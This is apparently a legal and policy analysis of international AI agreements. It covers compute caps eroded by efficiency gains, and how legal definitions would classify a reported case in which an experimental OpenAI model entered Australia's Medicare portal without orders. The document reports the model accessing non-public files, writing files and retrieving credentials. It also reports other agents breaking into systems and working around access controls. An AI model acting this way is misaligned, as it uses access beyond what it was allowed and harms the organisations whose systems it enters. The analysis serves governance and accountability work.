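The table applies this to a model that takes exactly 10^24 operations to train when the treaty begins. The third column gives the training time on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that anyone may own without monitoring. The last column gives the amount of computing that would have been needed at the start to reach the capability possible under the cap.

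| Years after the start | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | What a 10^24 cap allows, in starting-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 2.4 × 10^26 |

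After five years, a company that obeys the cap could build a model that would have needed 243 times the permitted computing at the start. Monitoring fails sooner, because the approval threshold is a hundredth of the cap and 3^*t* reaches 100 after about four years and two months. From then on, anyone with 16 chips could train a model as capable as the treaty's original cap allowed, in little more than a week, without telling anybody.

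How long the monitoring would last depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency improved by half each year, the monitoring would last more than 11 years. If AI systems took over much of the research and efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would last two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

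The draft has two remedies. The first is to let the technical body lower the limits, at first for 30 days and then for longer if the United States and China both agreed. But as the limits fell, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The second is to ban research that makes training more efficient or otherwise advances towards superintelligence. This could slow the erosion, but officials would again have to decide which research to forbid without a number to guide them, which the cap was meant to avoid. A more efficient training method, for example, might help a hospital read scans or help a company build a dangerous model.

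### When would the limits end?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when governments should relax a compute cap. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed the agreement. He agrees that a cap alone would not pause progress, because data and training methods would continue to improve.

Finke compared agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave. He recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end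 it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far.

The short term would make the agreement easier to sign, since no government would have to give up the most powerful AI indefinitely. But five years is long enough for efficiency gains to multiply what a fixed cap allows by 243. To prevent this, the cap would have to fall during the term, or the ban on research would have to work.

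Finke thinks limits on capability might not need such conditions, because they would apply directly to what makes a system dangerous. For instance, governments could forbid a system that can copy itself without help, or one that can carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. He still prefers a cap with an exit for now. Nobody has written a definition of such levels that a determined developer couldn't get round, and governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to forbid.

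A compute cap is therefore the easiest of these limits to write down and check, but probably the hardest for the United States and China to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. A cap at 10^24 operations would stop both countries' companies from training new models on their present scale, whereas a ban on using AI to attack hospitals would barely affect their business. Baker and colleagues add that checking compliance with a technical rule does not show whether the rule addresses the danger. A low threshold would be easier to justify if crossing it required notification instead of being banned, because setting it too low would then mean extra paperwork for a company, not the loss of its product. Governments that accepted a cap would gain time, but before lifting it they would have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and which precautions are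 enough.

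## How would each definition classify a model that entered a government system without orders?

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without anyone ordering it to. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. A ban on misuse does not fit this case because it requires a person with a forbidden purpose. A compute cap does not fit either, because it applies before a model has done anything.

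### What happened

OpenAI was training and evaluating a model that it did not intend to release and that did not have all the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had difficulty finding the information and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take".

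Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

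OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion at the time. In July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it began reviewing earlier tests, and by 12 August its security team had documented the intrusion. Four weeks later the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

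Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned it was better to send partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

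### What the two sides accept and dispute

Both sides accept that the model had no permission to enter and that it reached non-public files. In *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), Albanese said the government did not believe the model had accessed personal information, though a forensic investigation was continuing. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

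Albanese said the model had written files to the server. OpenAI's public account at first mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). But OpenAI had already told Services Australia, in its 10 September email, that the model had created a small test file. On 28 September the company publicly conceded that the model "wrote files".

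OpenAI also wrote in its 10 September email that it had no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, but in its 28 September statement it said the model had retrieved some. Any agreement that relies on a company's first notice should therefore require corrections.

Whether the event was a "hack" is harder to settle. Albanese used the word, while Novaknown objected that the portal was a public service offering downloadable statistics to anyone. That objection is now much weaker, because OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". But the company calls the event "a new kind of cyber incident", and Kwon told the inquiry it was accidental. The event was a hack if the word covers any unauthorised entry, but it may not have been if a hack requires a person who meant to break in.

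Albanese also assumed the model had a commercial reason to research spending on medicines. OpenAI describes the question as one of many it uses to train models to find and analyse public information. Both accounts can be true, since a company trains models to sell them, but neither suggests that anyone wanted Australia's restricted files.

The phrase "without orders" also needs care. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In the Medicare case, too, people at OpenAI chose the task, ran the model without its full safeguards and gave it access to the internet, but nobody ordered it to enter the government system.

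An Australian task force is investigating the case, and in October the government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Other sites and other companies

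OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. The Queenslander's *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that Albanese said the further cases reinforced the need for global standards.

OpenAI used its own threshold to decide which cases to disclose. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company did not consider the incident at the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because it "seemed consistent with public access". Yet OpenAI said in its own statement that its agents had tried to bypass the institute's access controls and failed. The institute would have had good reason to want to know about this near miss.

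Anthropic has had similar problems. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Some of the sites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered four cases that were more serious, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

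In one case, a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Under the law of state responsibility, it matters a great deal whether a public institute or a private company was running the model.

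### When does a model's act become a state's act?

A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, including public institutes, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The International Law Commission included this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as customary law. In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by mistake and hurt nobody. India called it an accident and later dismissed three officers, but it never denied that the missile was its own.

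A government institute that runs an AI model is probably in the same position. If the British institute's test had led Mythos 5 into a Belmoran ministry's files, the United Kingdom could hardly escape responsibility by saying that no official had chosen the ministry. Its lawyers might argue that a model's unplanned decision is not the conduct of a state organ, and no international court has ruled on that. The missile example gives good reason to doubt this argument, because a state that deploys a machine is normally responsible for what the machine does. But attribution alone would not make the entry unlawful, and on the British view, merely entering a foreign system breaks no separate rule of sovereignty.

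OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, so the Medicare intrusion would be an American act only if the government had instructed, directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in the Nicaragua case, where it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses because the US government had lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. A licence, a subsidy or a government contract for other work would not meet that standard. Nobody has produced evidence that the American government played any part in the intrusion.

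Suppose Arvia's health ministry hires a company to research drug prices in Belmora, and the company's model breaks into a Belmoran server to get them. According to the commission's commentary on the articles, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private contractor does not generally assume the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Arvia's responsibility depends on whether the break-in was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. Arvia could not use this defense if the ministry's own staff had run the model. Governments that want to avoid responsibility for unpredictable models therefore have an incentive to let contractors run them.

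A state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards by adopting it as its own. In 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it. Australia could have made a similar argument against the United States if Washington had obtained the Medicare files from OpenAI, announced that the model had done the right thing and refused to return the files.

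Due diligence could apply without any of this, because it concerns a government's own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships, without establishing who had laid them. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. Australia's claim would likewise depend on what the American government knew. OpenAI itself did not discover the intrusion until weeks after it ended, and a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's, so Australia would probably fail to prove a breach even if the duty is binding.

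The next case could be different because American officials now know, from OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations and Anthropic's briefing of the White House, that models under test sometimes enter other people's systems. Belmora could argue that a government with this knowledge should require companies to isolate such tests. Arvia would reply that knowing about a general danger is not the same as knowing about a particular act. States have not agreed on which view is right.

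If the entry is not the act of a state and no state failed in its duty, Australia may not take countermeasures against the United States. Australia can still prosecute the company, restrict its business or ask the US government for help.

### Liability without fault

The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects avoids most of these questions. A launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim has to prove the damage and its cause, but not that anyone was careless. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so it is also liable for damage caused by a private company's rocket launched from its territory.

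In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, mostly for finding and removing the debris, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid three million without admitting liability. Canada never had to show that Soviet engineers had intended the crash or even made a mistake.

A similar rule for AI would let Australia claim compensation from the United States without examining anyone's intentions. It would also make a claim less hostile, because a state can owe compensation for an accident without having broken any prohibition. But the space convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, so copying statistics would not count. Australia's best claim would be for the cost of closing the portal, moving the data and investigating. The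 drafters would need to say whether the rule covers such costs.

The equivalent of a launching state would also be hard to identify when a model's developer, user and servers are in different countries. Governments accepted strict liability for space objects when launches were few and states carried out nearly all of them. By contrast, OpenAI's review alone covered billions of training and evaluation runs. A government would probably demand power over such runs before it agreed to pay for any damage they caused.

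### The case under every definition

The table applies the definitions to the Medicare intrusion. The treaties on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and incidents at sea do not concern software, so their rows use invented rules that follow each treaty's drafting method. The last row does the same with the space convention. New York's law uses California's definition but does not take effect until 2027.

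| Definition | Does it cover the Medicare case? | What decides | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | No | No state carried out the entry | Proof that a state directed it, though states dispute whether entry alone is a breach |
| Prohibited intervention | No | No state and no coercion | A state using the access to force a change in Australian policy |
| Use of force or armed attack | No | No state and no effects like those of armed force | A state's involvement and grave harm |
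| UN norm on critical infrastructure | No | No state did it or knowingly supported it | A state's support, and damage to a service that Australia considers critical |
| Due diligence | Probably not | No sign that the American government knew | Evidence that it knew and could have acted |
| Definition of Aggression | No | No state used armed force | An armed act by a state |
| Draft terrorism convention | No | Nobody wanted to intimidate or compel anyone | That purpose, and serious harm |
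| Illegal access under the cybercrime convention | Unclear | Whether a person intended the entry | An employee who told the model to break in |
| Total ban on unauthorised entry, like the nuclear test ban | Yes | The model had no permission | Permission from Services Australia |
| Ban based on purpose, like that on chemical weapons | No | The purpose was ordinary research | Evidence that OpenAI wanted restricted files |
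| List of acts forbidden to armed forces, like that for ships | No | A company ran the model | A military operator |
| OECD incident | Arguable | Whether Australia's costs count as harm to property | Copied patient records |
| OECD hazard | Yes | The same behaviour could plausibly cause harm elsewhere | Proof that it could not |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | No | A general research model is not normally high-risk | A high-risk system that causes a listed harm in the EU |
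| EU duty for general-purpose models | Probably not | The model was internal, and no listed harm occurred | A model on the EU market and a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's law | Probably not | No injury, and no known deception of OpenAI | Deception that shows a much greater catastrophic risk |
| American–Chinese channel | No | Australia does not take part | A Chinese portal, and an agreed meaning of "serious" |
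| Four-question notification test | Yes | The model exceeded its instructions and reached another country | Permission from Services Australia |
| Geneva description of autonomous weapons | No | No weapon and no death | A weapon that kills |
| Rule that only a person may launch an attack | Unclear | Whether copying files is an attack, and whether setting the task launched it | A definition of "attack" that includes entry |
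| Ban on attacks on named targets | No | A statistics portal is not a nuclear command system | A longer list of targets, and a state as the attacker |
| Ban on model misuse | No if it requires a bad purpose, unclear if it includes negligence | How much care OpenAI owed | A specific precaution that the company had to take and did not |
| Red line against models breaking into systems | Yes | What the model did | Permission from Services Australia |
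| "Meaningful uplift" threshold | No answer | It measures how much a model helps a person | A person who wanted to break in |
| Cap of 10^24 training operations | Not the entry, but probably the training | The size of the training run | A much smaller model |
| Liability without fault, as for space objects | Probably not | Copied statistics are not injury or property damage | A rule that counts the cost of investigation and repair |

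Prosecutors would struggle most with illegal access, because they would have to prove intent. They probably could not convict an engineer who only asked about skin medicines. They might have a better case against the company, since Australia's Criminal Code lets them prove a company's intent by showing that its culture tolerated or led to an offence. The convention is not yet in force, so any charge would rest on Australian law.

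### Three variants

The definitions diverge further in three variants of the case. In the first, a foreign intelligence service orders the model to enter the portal and take the same files. In the second, a criminal who hopes to sell the credentials gives that order. In the third, nobody gives an order, but the model enters a hospital's network while looking for its figures and shuts the network down for two days, and one patient dies.

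| Definition | A state gives the order | A criminal gives the order | The model disables a hospital by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Disputed: yes for the African Union's members, no for the United Kingdom | No | No, unless a state ran the model |
| Due diligence | Not needed, because the state itself acted | Applies if a government knew and let the criminal continue | Disputed: depends on what a government knew and had to prevent |
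| Illegal access | Yes, for the officers involved | Yes | Unclear |
| Ban based on purpose | Depends on whether spying is a permitted purpose | Yes | No |
| List of acts forbidden to armed forces | Yes, if the service is military and the list includes entry | No | No |
| OECD incident | Arguable | Arguable, but yes if the sale causes losses | Yes, and a serious one |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful, because the death occurs outside the EU |
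| California's law | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the developer had lost control of the model |
| Four-question notification test | Yes, unless states exempt their own operations | Yes | Yes |
| Rule that only a person may launch an attack | No breach | No breach | A breach if a state ran the model and the shutdown counts as an attack |
| Ban on model misuse | Yes, if it includes spying | Yes | Only if it includes negligence |
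| "Meaningful uplift" threshold | Depends on what the officers could do without the model | Depends on the criminal's skills | No answer |
| Liability without fault | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

The remaining definitions apply to all three variants as they do to the original case. For instance, the total ban and the red line still cover the entry, and the definition of aggression still does not. The one exception is the hospital's closure, which is no longer a hazard under the OECD's terms because the harm has happened.

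The rule that only a person may launch an attack permits the spy's operation, because a person ordered it, and could forbid only the accident. That makes some sense for preventing a war that nobody chose, but it would protect government data poorly.

The classification of the hospital case also depends heavily on who runs the model. If a private company runs it, the death is not a use of force by any state. If a public institute does, lawyers would have to decide whether one death and a two-day closure have the scale and effects of armed force, and whether an accident can be a use of force. Governments have not agreed on either point.

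### Clear answers and old disputes

Three rules cover the Medicare case and all its variants regardless of motive: the total ban on unauthorised entry, the red line against break-ins and the four-question test. The first two depend on permission, and Services Australia knows whether it gave permission, so it does not need OpenAI's records or an agreed theory of autonomy. But both bans would also forbid espionage, and if governments exempted espionage, Australia would again have to find out who gave the order.

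The Medicare case also clearly falls outside the rules on force, intervention and aggression. It is too minor, and too loosely connected to any government, to reach their thresholds, even though states have not settled what those thresholds are. If a state ordered the model to copy exactly the same files, the dispute over sovereignty would again apply in full.

Definitions that depend on intent handle deliberate crimes well but accidents poorly. Definitions that depend on harm cover the hospital case but leave the portal case in doubt, even though the model may have made the same kind of decision in both. A misuse rule that included negligence could cover both cases, but Australia and the United States would then have to agree on how carefully a company must test its models.

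If the two governments had instead adopted the four-question test before 2026, along with a domestic rule requiring companies to notify their government within 12 hours, Australia would have learned of the intrusion by about 14 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August. The notice would still have come eight weeks after the model entered the portal, because OpenAI had not looked earlier.
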